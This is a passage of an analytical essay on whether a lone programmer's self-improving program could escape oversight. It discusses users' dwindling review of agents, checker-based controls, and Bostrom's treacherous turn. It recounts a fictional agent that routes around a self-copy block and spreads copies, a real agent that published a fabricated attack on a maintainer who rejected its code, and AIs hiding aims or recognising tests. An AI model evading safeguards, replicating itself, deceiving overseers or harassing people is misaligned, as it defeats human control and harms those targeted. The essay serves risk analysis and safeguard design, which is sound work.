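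A story from the same project illustrates steps 3 and 4. A company's assistant always asks for confirmation before it acts. The finance director admits to approving its emails without always knowing who the recipients are, because the emails always turn out well. A year after the assistant's launch, the board follows its suggestions as if they were orders, although it still formally asks for permission.

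Step 2 depends on whether the program's gains continue. If they level off, as EURISKO's did, the person may keep up with it indefinitely.

Step 3 can happen without any manipulation. Suppose reviewing one of the tuner's changes takes two minutes, and one change in 100 has a fault that takes an hour to repair. Reviewing 100 changes takes 200 minutes and saves 60, so these faults alone don't justify reviews. Suppose also that one change in 10,000 destroys 1,000 hours of work. That is an average loss of six minutes per change, which makes a two-minute review worthwhile. But an author who has reviewed 500 changes has a 95% chance of never having seen the serious fault, and may reasonably conclude that reviews are a waste of time.

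Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found some of the drift that step 3 predicts. New users of Claude Code let it run without approvals in about 20% of sessions, and users who had completed 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

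However, experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic suggests that they had stopped approving every step and were watching for trouble instead. This is weak evidence that users don't simply become neglectful with experience, because the figures don't show whether they interrupted at the right moments. People who distrusted the agent may also have stopped using it well before their 750th session.

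One reader of *Paths to failure* thought takeover from within needed very few assumptions, because it would probably be easy to train a model to predict what the people in the system would do. But predicting people's usual choices is different from doing their job. The person is there to refuse some requests, and a program that always predicted "yes" would miss every refusal, even though it would be right about 97% of Claude Code's requests.

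Several things could keep the division stable. The person could review whole plans, since people seem to give plans more thought than single commands. The programmer could also keep the permissions on a separate computer that the program cannot alter, and add an independent checker. Claude Code's "auto mode" works somewhat like this. A second program examines each action and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own systems. If it blocks three actions in a row or twenty in one session, Claude Code resumes asking the person. In the experiment with testers, this checker caught 89% of the dangerous commands and did no worse in long sessions. But a program that keeps improving may eventually find whatever its checker misses.

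The program can also return decisions to the person. Anthropic found that Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. This helps only if the program can recognise when it should ask, and a tuner that has no information that photographs matter will not ask about them.

The *Conflating* post suggests making obedience the program's main goal. Such a program would have no reason to resist correction, because the correction is itself an instruction. The person can order it to explain its plans, check that it has understood, or shut down. Even if it follows instructions only approximately at first, the person can use it to find and repair its own faults. This is the most promising answer to step 5, but it does little about step 4, because an obedient program still takes control if the person tells it to "do whatever you think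 best".

Bruiger doubts that there is much room between a tool and an autonomous system. If there is any, he thinks it is "likely narrow and implies instability", because the abilities people want from the tool may require full autonomy. He gives no way to measure this room, and its size probably differs from task to task. For example, a person can supervise the tuner's work on sorting routines long after it surpasses them at programming, because they can still check the results.

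*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes a related argument about society as a whole. It argues that as AI replaces human work and thought, it can weaken voting, consumer choice and other ways people influence the economy, culture and the state, even without a sudden takeover. The lone programmer's position is simpler and in one way worse, because the tuner may need its author only for electricity and a password, while a government will still need many people for a long time.

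O'Connell and colleagues go further and propose a "singleton attractor hypothesis", according to which all AI systems eventually converge on a single set of goals. They expect one misaligned AI to become dominant, whether power is initially held by one system or many, and by people or machines. They expect misalignment because they assume that AI will become uncontrollable before anyone can give it a provably beneficial goal. They also argue that a more intelligent AI gains nothing by cooperating with a weaker one, because it can acquire any of the weaker one's skills. But it may still save time by delegating some work to the weaker system. Takeover from within is plausible even without the larger hypothesis, and it is the more relevant danger for a lone programmer.

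### A runaway agent and an angry blog post

Another story from the same project, published in June 2023, follows a small group that builds a self-improving agent. The agent sends requests to other people's language models and rewrites the code that decides what to ask them. Its goal is to raise its average score on tests such as chess problems and mathematics. The developers add a routine to stop it from running copies of itself, test it in a closed environment, and then connect it to a network of other agents. They watch it closely at first, but later check it only occasionally.

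At first the routine works, producing an error whenever the agent tries to copy itself. The agent treats the error as a bug and gets around it with an outside model's help. A developer finds the server full of copies and switches it off, but test results keep arriving from copies running elsewhere.

The agent begins as a hybrid, since people set its goal and forbid one kind of action. By the test of whether removing the person would make a difference, it becomes autonomous once copies are running beyond the developers' reach. While every copy is on the developers' server, one person can stop them all, even though the agent has already broken a rule.

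It is harder to say whose goals it serves. The copies still have the goal that the developers wrote, but the ones that spread are those that best avoid deletion, so the population comes to favour survival, though no person or program chose this. Later, one powerful copy persuades people to follow its instructions while they repair the damage from a war among the agents. The program then chooses the actions and people carry them out, the reverse of the usual hybrid. Because the story is fiction, it is not evidence of how likely any of this is, but it shows that the definitions have to depend on who chooses the actions, not on who carries them out.

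A real case from February 2026 is harder to classify. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh describes what happened after he rejected a code change from an AI agent, MJ Rathbun. He is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used library for drawing graphs. He rejected the change because the project, to control a surge of poor machine-written code, required a human contributor who could show that they understood any new code. The agent then researched him online and published a post of about 1,100 words that accused him of prejudice and insecurity and presented invented details as facts. It later apologised.

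The agent ran on OpenClaw, free software that lets people run AI agents on their own computers. Its operator later told Shambaugh anonymously that it was a "social experiment". They had told the agent to find and fix bugs in scientific software and blog about its work. When it reported a comment, they usually replied, "you respond, dont ask me". They denied ordering the attack or reading the post before it appeared, but left the agent running for six days afterwards.

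OpenClaw agents keep their standing instructions in a plain-English file, SOUL.md. This agent's file included combative instructions on two lines, one not to back down if it was right and the other to champion free speech. The file also invited the agent to rewrite it: "This file is yours to evolve." The operator did not know when the two combative lines had been added or changed. Like the tuner's goal, the instructions were readable, but this helped little because nobody read them regularly.

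Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published the post without direction, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a person was posing as an AI. He found that the agent had been active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, and had published the post eight hours into that period. This is good evidence that software was doing the routine work, but weaker evidence about the post itself, because the operator could have sent a message at any time and no outsider has the agent's full logs.

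If the operator ordered the post, the agent was only a tool for harassment. If the operator wrote the combative lines, the agent was a hybrid in which a person set the goals and the program acted. If the agent added those lines itself, it was also choosing some of its goals, so it was much closer to the autonomous case. Shambaugh thinks that most likely the operator wrote some lines and the agent edited or added others.

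Shambaugh argues that the difference matters little to the public, because each version shows that personal attacks have become easy to carry out and hard to trace. It matters more to anyone trying to prevent another attack, because locking the file would stop an agent from rewriting its instructions but would not stop an operator from writing aggressive ones. For the programmer of a self-improving system, the incident is a good reason to keep goals and permissions where the program cannot edit them.

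### One person's goals and everyone else's

If the programmer succeeds and the program reliably does what they want, this could be good for other people because it is easier to achieve than the alternatives. The *Conflating* post argues that an AI which follows one person's instructions does not need a complete account of human values, and that its operator can correct its mistakes. Such an AI could later help design a system that serves everyone.

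The post also admits that this "leaves fallible, selfish humans in charge". A later post, *Problems with instruction following as an alignment target*, still leans towards obedience for the first general AI, but objects to anyone building one yet. It adds that the people who will make the decision have an extra motive to believe in this approach, because it lets them stay in control.

Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025), a rough research note, compares a person who uses AI to seize the world with an AI that seizes it for itself. It tentatively concludes that the person would be worse. People who take power are more likely than average to be narcissistic or callous, and some would act out of revenge or sadism. AI companies reward their models for honesty and kindness more consistently than evolution or society rewards people for them.

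The note also gives reasons for preferring the person. Most people like friendship, love and games, but an AI's values could be almost anything. A ruler who was completely secure and had plenty of everything would have less reason to mistreat others.

The comparison changes for a lone symbolic programmer because a hand-written program has had no training in kindness, so one of Forethought's main reasons for trusting the AI does not apply. The programmer is also less likely to be a power-seeker, since someone who set out to write faster loops may have had no interest in ruling anyone. But an ordinary person who discovers what the program can do may shut it down or hand it over, so those who still have such a program a year later will mostly be people who chose to keep the power it gave them.

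In his 2004 essay *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky argued that an AI should serve everyone. He proposed that it work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be, and then act where those wishes agreed. He wrote that the programmers "do not deserve, a priori, to cast a vote larger than anyone else". He also wanted to keep humanity from regretting the programmers' choices forever. If people would predictably come to hate the result, the system should change its rules or shut itself down.

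Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* objects more bluntly to serving one person, saying that people who build an AI to do only what they want are "being jerks to everyone else". It also gives the example of the ancient Greeks setting a superintelligence's goals. They might have asked for glorious deaths in battle, and later generations would have had to live with that decision. A modern programmer's moral views may look just as bad in a few centuries.

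Serving everyone also raises problems. In a 2023 addition to the Arbital page, Yudkowsky discusses a scheme in which people bargain over the future, and a random person becomes dictator if they fail to agree. Suppose that 99% of people would create a world worth 1 point to everyone else, and 1% would create a hell worth −100. The expected value of the lottery is 0.99 − 1 = −0.01, so the majority would prefer nothing to the lottery. The cruel minority could therefore demand almost everything in return for not creating hell. Yudkowsky accepted this as reason enough to reject the random dictator as a starting point. He added that ordinary humans probably shouldn't try to implement his proposal anyway.

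*Intent alignment should not be the goal for AGI x-risk reduction* argues that AI should follow values that society has chosen democratically, because these have broad support. It claims that an AI that merely does what its user intends carries a much higher risk of catastrophe, and that solving intent alignment first could even increase the danger. This worry is reasonable if many people would own such systems, since some would use them to do harm. If only one person owned such a system, the risk would depend mainly on that person.

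A lone programmer cannot choose the democratic option either. They cannot hold a vote on a program that nobody else knows about, and if they try to guess what everyone wants, the result still depends on their own judgment. Yudkowsky acknowledged that his own proposal had a similar limit, because the programmers would have to write the first definition of what people want, and that definition could affect the outcome.

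The strongest argument for an AI that serves one person is that it might be a temporary step. The Arbital page recommends that a project's first advanced AI should carry out limited tasks, and that everyone involved should agree in advance what a later, more ambitious one will do. Members of a large project could object if its leaders broke that agreement, but a lone programmer would be the only person deciding whether to give up control.

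## Why the system can look harmless, and who would notice

A programmer can decide to give up control only after realising what the program has become. Under Premise 5, the programmer realises this too late, because the program looks harmless until then.

Suppose the tuner has run for a year without doing any damage. Its clean record has four possible explanations:

- It is benign. It does what its author wants and would go on doing so with more ability and in new surroundings.
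- It is too weak to do harm. It would delete safety checks in other people's programs if it could reach them.
- Its harmful behaviour appears only in conditions that have not yet arisen.
- It conceals its aims, because it has worked out that its author would otherwise stop it.

### Telling the explanations apart

Waiting another month will not help, since all four explanations predict another quiet month. The author needs experiments in which they predict different results.

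A program that is harmless only because it is weak may leave failed attempts in the logs. If the tuner tries to change a file outside its permitted folders, the computer blocks the change and records an error. A log full of such errors suggests that only the permissions are keeping it harmless. The author can also put a copy on an isolated computer with fake accounts and files, lift the restrictions and see what it does. This test can't show what the tuner would do with the abilities it will have ten versions later.

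When harm depends on unusual conditions, varying the tests helps more than adding to their number. Suppose one of the tuner's rules corrupts files when the clock goes back an hour in autumn, which affects one run in 10,000. A thousand ordinary tests have a 90% chance of missing the fault, and the programmer would need about 30,000 for a 95% chance of finding it. A single test would find it if the programmer thought to test clock changes.

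A system that is concealing something should behave differently when it is watched. To test for this, the programmer can start two copies from the same saved state and give them the same work, with detailed logging switched on for only one. A symbolic program takes exactly the same steps from the same starting point if its inputs and random numbers are the same, so any difference between the copies must come from the logging.

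A difference in behaviour may still have an innocent cause. The tuner might learn that logging slows everything down and skip its longest searches whenever logging is on. Its author would then see the program attempt much less during inspections than overnight, when logging is off, although none of its rules refers to an observer. Identical behaviour shows only that logging made no difference, since a capable program might have recognised the whole arrangement as a test.

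### The treacherous turn

*Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from *Superintelligence*, tells a story about misplaced confidence. Over many years, driverless vehicles and military robots have fewer accidents as they become more intelligent, and people conclude that smarter AI is safer AI. Researchers then test a seed AI in a sandbox, an isolated environment. It becomes more cooperative as it gets smarter, so they let it out, with fatal results.

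He calls this a treacherous turn. Like his AI that calculates digits of pi, the weak AI cooperates until it is strong enough that it no longer needs to, and then strikes "without warning or provocation". The researchers' evidence was accurate, but an unsafe AI that understood the benefits of cooperating would have produced the same record as a safe one.

The AI could mislead its programmers even if it didn't care about its own survival. If it expects them to replace it with a system that has a similar goal, it might deliberately malfunction in a way that gives them false confidence in their next design.

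A turn can also happen without any earlier deceit. In Bostrom's example, an AI has the goal of making its project's sponsor happy. At first it can do this only by giving helpful answers and earning money. Later, it becomes intelligent enough to realise that electrodes in the sponsor's brain would work better. A tuner with the goal of saving computing time has to write faster code while it has learned only about loops. Once it learns about schedules, it can save more time by cancelling its author's jobs. The early version has no hidden plan for an inspection to find.

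The legal scholar John Danaher compares Bostrom's reasoning to sceptical theism. Sceptical theists argue that people's failure to see a good reason for terrible suffering is not evidence that God has none, since God's reasons may be beyond human understanding. Likewise, if an AI's good behaviour could always be a trick, no amount of it seems to count as evidence that the AI is safe.

People have reasoned this way about one another. The LessWrong user jrincayc quotes Earl Warren, then California's attorney general, who said at a hearing in February 1942 that the absence of sabotage in the state since the war began was "the most ominous sign in our whole situation". He took it to mean that saboteurs were waiting for the right moment. The US government interned more than 100,000 people of Japanese descent that year.

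Probability theory rules out the extreme version of this argument. If a failed test would make a dangerous aim more likely, a passed test must make it less likely, though perhaps only slightly. Suppose the author thinks there is a 10% chance that the tuner has a dangerous aim. A safe tuner passes each test 99% of the time, and a dangerous one passes 95% of the time because it usually recognises tests. One pass lowers the 10% to 9.6%, and ten independent passes lower it to about 7%. If the dangerous tuner could not recognise tests and passed only half of them, ten passes would lower the figure to about 0.01%. Good behaviour is therefore much weaker evidence of safety if the program can tell when it is being tested.

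Anthropic and OpenAI have both reported that some trained models mention in their written reasoning that a situation looks like a test. This may not carry over to a symbolic program, because trained models learn from vast amounts of text, including discussions of AI testing and stories about machines that deceive their makers. The tuner has not learned from any text. To recognise a test and respond strategically, it would need concepts for tests, its author and what its author might do, along with rules that connect them.

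Hand-written code can still recognise tests if a person designs it to. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software detected official emissions tests and cut pollution during them. Researchers who could not see the code found the discrepancy by measuring emissions on the road. A coding agent that writes rules for the tuner could also build some of its knowledge of tests into those rules, deliberately or not.

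### Whether readable rules help

A person can read a rule without understanding its effects, as Lenat found with EURISKO's H59, which took credit for other rules' work.

Rules that are harmless separately can also cause harm together. Suppose one of the tuner's rules skips rereading a file if its recorded date has not changed. Another restores the original date after editing a file, to keep the archive in order. With both rules active, a program may keep using a file's old contents after the file has changed.

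If the tuner starts with 200 rules, there are 19,900 pairs of rules. If it grows to 10,000 rules, there are almost 50 million. Someone who spent a minute on each and worked eight hours every day could read the 10,000 rules in about 21 days, but checking every pair would take 285 years. Some faults appear only when three or more rules interact.

Search tools make this much more manageable. The author can list every rule that deletes a file, or every rule that checks whether logging is on. Nobody can search a large trained network so precisely. But a search finds only what the author thinks to look for, and a self-improving program may invent its own concepts. For example, a concept the tuner has labelled C4071 might be true whenever someone has pressed a key in the past five minutes. In practice, it would mean "my author is here", but a search for "author" would not find it.

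Readable memory makes it difficult for a program to start concealing its plans, because it must first form a plan to conceal them, and the programmer could read that plan. Inspection is therefore most useful when it starts early and happens often. If the tuner changes 20 rules a day, the programmer can review them daily. After a month without review, there are 600 changes, some of them to rules that had already been changed, and the programmer may no longer understand the program well enough to judge them.

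### What customers would notice

If the programmer sells the tuner, its customers will judge it too. *AI origin question*, a short LessWrong post by hairyfigment (2015), asked how general AI might arise if nobody capable was working on safety. The suggestions included an improved version of Apple's assistant Siri, programs for advertising or trading shares, and "an artificial programmer". Several of these products could only work by influencing people, so their makers might see growing skill at manipulation as a sign of success.

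A reader called Manfred doubted that general AI would arise by mistake, because anyone with enough knowledge to build it accidentally could also build it on purpose. In reply, hairyfigment asked whether someone would have used that knowledge to make money before realizing it was enough to build general AI.

Another reader, TheAncientGeek, thought that an AI descended from something like Siri would probably be friendly, since the market selects friendly agents. A third, gjm, answered that the market selects "friendly-looking agents". His examples included companies that knowingly sell cars with dangerous defects, and wine containing poisonous chemicals because they taste nice. TheAncientGeek replied that the software of the time was too simple to deceive anyone, that the people who wrote and sold it had chosen the bad behaviour, and that buyers could respond by choosing honest products or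 demanding regulation.

TheAncientGeek was right about where the deception came from, but selection can favour a misleading product even if nobody is deceiving anyone. Customers can easily measure how much faster the tuner makes their programs but are much less likely to notice a missing safety check, so a version that removes such checks may sell better. Many customers would help expose rare faults, since they would use the tuner in thousands of different ways, but they would do little to expose a program that waited until it was strong enough to act. An author who never sells the tuner gets no help from customers.

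### Thresholds that a small project never reaches

Regulators often look for large amounts of computing power, because developers of the strongest networks need thousands of expensive chips. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are calculations on numbers with fractional parts (European Commission, *Article 51*, version current to 27 July 2026).

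According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the provider must then notify the Commission within two weeks, test the model, reduce any serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. A lower figure, 10²³ operations, helps to identify a model as general-purpose if it can also generate language or turn text into images or video.

The Commission gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Its evaluation unit had 36 staff just before enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The 10²⁵ threshold dates from 2023, and tens of models would soon exceed it, according to Bertuzzi (2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory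 threshold a looming test*). Raising the threshold would reduce the unit's workload but move it even further from anything one person could build.

A powerful gaming chip performs about 7.3 × 10¹³ operations a second. At full speed, it would take 43 years to reach 10²³ operations and more than 4,000 years to reach 10²⁵. Even these figures overstate the tuner's chance of attracting attention, because it mostly compares symbols, which takes few floating-point operations, and it has no training run in the usual sense.

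The law can still apply to small systems, but someone has to know they exist. A model below the lower figure can count as general-purpose if it handles a wide range of tasks well. The Commission can also designate a model as a systemic risk because of its capabilities, on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel.

The duties also depend on whether a model is placed on the EU market. The definition reproduced in *AI Act Documents* excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Private use can count as placing a model on the market, for example when it is essential to a service for other people. A programmer who used a private tuner to speed up customers' programs might be covered, but one who kept it entirely to themselves probably would not.

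Limits on chips have the same weakness. *Thoughts on hardware limits to prevent AGI*, also by jrincayc, supports Yudkowsky's suggestion of shutting down large clusters of graphics chips, but points out that people could build clusters from ordinary processors. A cap on how many advanced chips each person can own would not affect someone whose program runs on a laptop.

The post therefore asks how weak a computer would have to be for any program on it to be safe. Its rough answers are:

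| Computer | Memory | Operations per second | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commodore 64 | 64 KiB | 25 thousand | Almost certainly safe |
| Cray-1 | 8 MiB | 160 million | Probably safe |
| Raspberry Pi 4B | 4 GiB | 13.5 billion | Unknown |
| IBM's Watson | 16 TiB | 80 trillion | Probably dangerous |
| A top-ten supercomputer | 1,000 TiB | 60 quadrillion | Almost certainly dangerous |

The Commodore 64 is considered harmless because it cannot hold a typical person's vocabulary of 20,000 words without compression, or simulate even a small block of molecules. An AI running on it therefore could not persuade anyone to release it or plan much in the physical world. The Cray-1's rating is based on experience, since ordinary desktop computers matched it by the late 1990s and nobody has built a general AI on one.

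These are reasonable guesses, but a program that improves code might not need fluent language or molecular physics. The post mentions SHRDLU, an early symbolic program that conversed in English using less than a megabyte of memory, though it knew fewer than 500 words and could discuss only toy blocks.

In a later post, *Use computers as powerful as in 1985 or AI controls humans*, jrincayc considers 64 KiB of total storage definitely safe and 2 MiB very likely safe. He or she would accept a limit of 512 KiB of memory and 2 MiB of disk space for everyone, as part of a wider programme to prevent human extinction. Such a limit might stop a lone programmer, but governments would have to remove nearly every modern computer and phone from use and stop people from joining permitted computers together. *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* mentions Yudkowsky's claim that human-level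 AI needs very little computing power. If he is right, a looser, more acceptable limit would probably fail.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Governments that cannot find the program through its hardware could watch people instead. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) explains why they might need to, comparing invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nuclear weapons turned out to be grey, because they require kilograms of material that is very hard to produce. If anyone could have made a bomb from glass, metal and a battery, many cities would probably have been destroyed.

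Bostrom's hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from breaking the law, and the world has no reliable way to solve its most serious problems of cooperation. People's motives also vary so much that a few, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. By devastation he means at least 15% of the world's people dying, or global output falling by more than half for over a decade. He considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true.

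Two of Bostrom's four types of vulnerability fit the lone programmer. If instructions for building a seed AI spread online and anyone could follow them, the danger would resemble that of easily made nuclear weapons, because someone would eventually use the instructions to cause mass destruction. If a well-meaning author failed to see what the program could become, the danger would be a hidden risk in the technology itself. Bostrom's discussion of hidden risks includes the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test, whose designers expected a yield of about 6 megatons because they assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would contribute nothing. That lithium did contribute, and the yield was 15 megatons.

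Bostrom imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" meant to stop individuals from causing mass destruction. Everyone would wear a tag with cameras and microphones, AI would examine the recordings as they arrive, and officials would review anything suspicious. It would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1% of the world's output. Encryption would not defeat it, because the cameras would record what people typed and what appeared on their screens.

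This system would catch a bomb-maker much more easily than it would catch the tuner's author. Bostrom notes that such surveillance depends on whether observers can tell dangerous preparations from activities that nobody wants to ban. Observers watching the tuner's author would see someone making loops run faster. To recognise the danger, they would have to understand the program better than its author does, and do the same for millions of other programmers' work.

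Bostrom acknowledges that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion and make people afraid to say anything unusual. Even an unused system would be "turnkey totalitarianism", ready for whoever took control of it. He suggests requiring several independent parties to approve its use, but does not decide whether the system would be worthwhile overall. His main reason for considering it in advance is that such a system would take years to build, and a dangerous discovery might give only days or hours of warning.

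*Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* objects that dangerous technologies usually have technological antidotes. Vaccines and better protective equipment can reduce the danger of engineered diseases without constant surveillance. Faster progress would also shorten the wait for an antidote. If a danger arrives in year 10 and its antidote in year 15, doubling the pace of all research moves them to years 5 and 7.5, which cuts the dangerous period from five years to two and a half. The post adds that governments make mistakes about which research to restrict, and that a global surveillance state would probably increase the risk of human extinction.

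The objection is a strong one against using surveillance to address every danger, but it is weaker when the danger is a rapidly improving AI, which might do its damage in weeks, well before an antidote arrived at either pace.

Ćirković's *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect* proposes two other responses. One is to map possible technologies in advance, so that people can identify the catastrophic ones and avoid developing them. This would be hard for a symbolic seed AI, since experts disagree about whether general intelligence needs ten more insights or thousands. The other is to resist totalitarianism, because he thinks it makes some of its victims want to destroy civilisation. His main illustration, a character in Cixin Liu's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, provides little evidence for this.

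Reducing the number of destructive people may also help less than it seems to. Suppose there are 10,000 of them, and the number needed to devastate civilisation is equally likely to have any order of magnitude from one to 10,000. Halving the group then lowers the probability of devastation from 100% to about 92%. Bostrom similarly estimates a reduction of 5 to 10%. Shrinking the group also does not address accidents caused by well-meaning programmers.

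### Precautions without total surveillance

Researchers could avoid publishing methods that would help other people build a dangerous seed AI. Bostrom illustrates the difficulty with the physicist Leo Szilard, who tried to persuade colleagues not to publish work on nuclear chain reactions. Few would listen unless he explained why, and explaining spread the idea. Secrets are also harder to keep as more people share them. If each of 100 people independently has a 1% chance of publishing, there is a 63% chance that at least one will.

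Secrecy also keeps away anyone who might notice a danger that a lone programmer has missed. Showing the code to one or two trusted experts before connecting it to the internet would be a sensible compromise, but it wouldn't happen if the programmer didn't think the program was worth showing to anyone.

Companies that provide coding agents could notice such a project without putting cameras in anyone's home. They could look for programs that rewrite their own rules, edit their own permissions or alter the code that scores them. Bostrom suggests a similar arrangement for biology, in which a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order so that customers would not need their own machines.

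Most of the programs a coding agent flagged as dangerous would be harmless. Suppose 10 of its million customers are building something dangerous, and its detector catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of everyone else. It would find nine dangerous projects among roughly 10,000 false alarms. Banning everyone it flagged would be unreasonable, but the agent could warn them that their program can edit its own scoring code and offer to move that code where the program can't edit it. This would mostly help careless programmers with good intentions. Anyone determined to avoid the detector could write the code by hand or use a downloaded model.

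Some general precautions would limit the damage from a runaway tuner even if everyone had mistaken it for a harmless tool. Organisations can repair weaknesses in their software, keep backups that no connected computer can change, and make sure that hospitals and power stations can operate offline. Banks can require a second person to approve unusual payments. These precautions would also limit the damage from an ordinary criminal or a faulty update. They would be most useful against a program only somewhat more capable than the people it faces. A far more capable program might find weaknesses that nobody had thought to repair, or persuade the second person to approve the payment.
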